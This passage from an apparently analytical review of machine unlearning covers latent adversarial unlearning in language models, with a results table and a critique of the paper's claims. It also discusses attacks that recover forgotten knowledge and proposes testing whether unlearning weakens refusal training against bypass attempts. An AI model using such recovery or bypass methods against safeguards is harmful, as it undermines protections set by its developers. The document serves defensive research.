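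Zhang and colleagues also put the trained encoder into other image generators without further training. Attack success fell from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the original generator, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper. Reusing the encoder is convenient, but it shows that the defense doesn't require removing anything from the UNet. An online service can make sure that everyone uses the new encoder, but a model's owner can't do this once the weights of the whole model are public.

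### Perturbing a language model from inside

A language model's input consists of separate words or parts of words, so an attacker can't move it by a tiny amount as with pixel values. Searching through possible wordings is slow. Yuan, Jin and colleagues avoid this in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) by perturbing the numbers inside the network. Their method, latent adversarial unlearning, repeats two stages:

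1. In the attack stage, the trainer adds a small vector to the representation at an early layer and adjusts it for six steps to make the model recall the forgotten answer.
2. In the defence stage, the trainer keeps this vector in place and updates the model's weights so that it fails to give the answer anyway.

If $h(x)$ is the representation of a question and $y$ the answer to forget, the objective is

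$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\kappa} L(\theta,h(x)+\delta,y).$$

This is the same reversal of adversarial training that RURK uses against residual knowledge in classifiers, except that the perturbation is inside the network.

In the tests, chat models had to forget well-known people, such as J.K. Rowling. The scores below measure how much of the reference answer the model reproduced. "Related" refers to neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep.

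| Method | Llama-3, forgotten | Llama-3, related | Llama-3.1, forgotten | Llama-3.1, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| Gradient ascent, adversarial | 57.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| NPO, adversarial | 15.5 | 63.3 | 18.7 | 58.6 |
| NPO + KL | 45.4 | 77.6 | 41.4 | 71.6 |
| NPO + KL, adversarial | 19.5 | 69.4 | 20.7 | 63.0 |

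Yuan and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of over 53.5% in forgetting, with a loss of less than 11.6% of related knowledge. Those figures are close to the averages for the NPO variants, but not to the results for gradient ascent. On Llama-3.1, adversarial gradient ascent scored 41% lower on related knowledge than the ordinary version. It scored 28.8 on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 61.2 for the original model, so their claim of almost no effect on general abilities doesn't hold in this case either.

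The summary also measures the loss relative to ordinary unlearning, which had already damaged the model. On Llama-3, adversarial NPO scored 24.3 points below the original model on related knowledge. Ordinary NPO accounts for 12.5 of those points and the adversarial stage for the other 11.8. Without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can say how much of this loss was necessary, or whether a score of 15.5 on the forgotten person is too low.

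The adversarial stage made forgetting last better. When Yuan and colleagues searched for inputs that would bring the knowledge back, the ordinary NPO models recovered nearly twice as much as the adversarially trained ones. The paper's headline figure for the weakness of ordinary unlearning, recovery in 55.2% of questions, includes much knowledge that the models had never lost. The attacks added at most about 15 percentage points, so these models must have scored about 40% before any attack.

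Even a small random vector, with no search, improved forgetting. Too many search steps made forgetting worse. Perturbing the input layer had no benefit, and perturbing late layers gave roughly the same result as ordinary NPO.

### Does unlearning weaken refusal training?

None of the studies discussed here tests whether unlearning weakens a language model's earlier refusal or adversarial training. Yuan and colleagues used chat models but measured reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency. They could have tested this on the same models by counting refusals of harmful requests before and after unlearning.

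The closest evidence is a further experiment by Dang and colleagues, who changed the wording of MMLU questions with four automated attacks. Accuracy was lower after unlearning in 34 of 36 comparisons with the original model. It fell by an average of 3.4 points with RMU and 13.5 with DPO + MSE. Part of this drop is a general loss of knowledge, since accuracy on unaltered questions also fell, by 1.6 and 4.9 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 285 questions, which would give a standard error of almost 3 points when accuracy is near 40%, so only the larger drops are clear. The noise remedy helped in some cases and did harm in others.

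This experiment shows that unlearning can make correct answers easier to disrupt. It provides little evidence about refusals, since a model could get more general-knowledge questions wrong under attack and still refuse every harmful request. Dang and colleagues also ran ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises machine-written hate speech, not whether it refuses to write it. Scores changed little, from 45.2 for the original model to between 44.0 and 46.0 for the nine unlearned models.

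Unlearning might make a model refuse less often or more often. The retained set in these experiments was Wikipedia text, which contains no refusals, so nothing in the objective directly protects refusal behavior. The same problem arises when a robust classifier is fine-tuned on clean images. DPO, however, trains the model to answer "I don't know", which might make it refuse more often, even in response to harmless questions.

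A useful test would start with a model that refuses harmful requests and has some resistance to attempts to bypass those refusals. The tester would make one copy unlearn an unrelated subject, so that missing knowledge wouldn't be mistaken for a refusal, and train a second copy for the same number of steps on the retained text alone. Comparing both copies with the original on harmful requests, with and without attacks, would separate the effect of unlearning from that of further training. The tester would also count refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.
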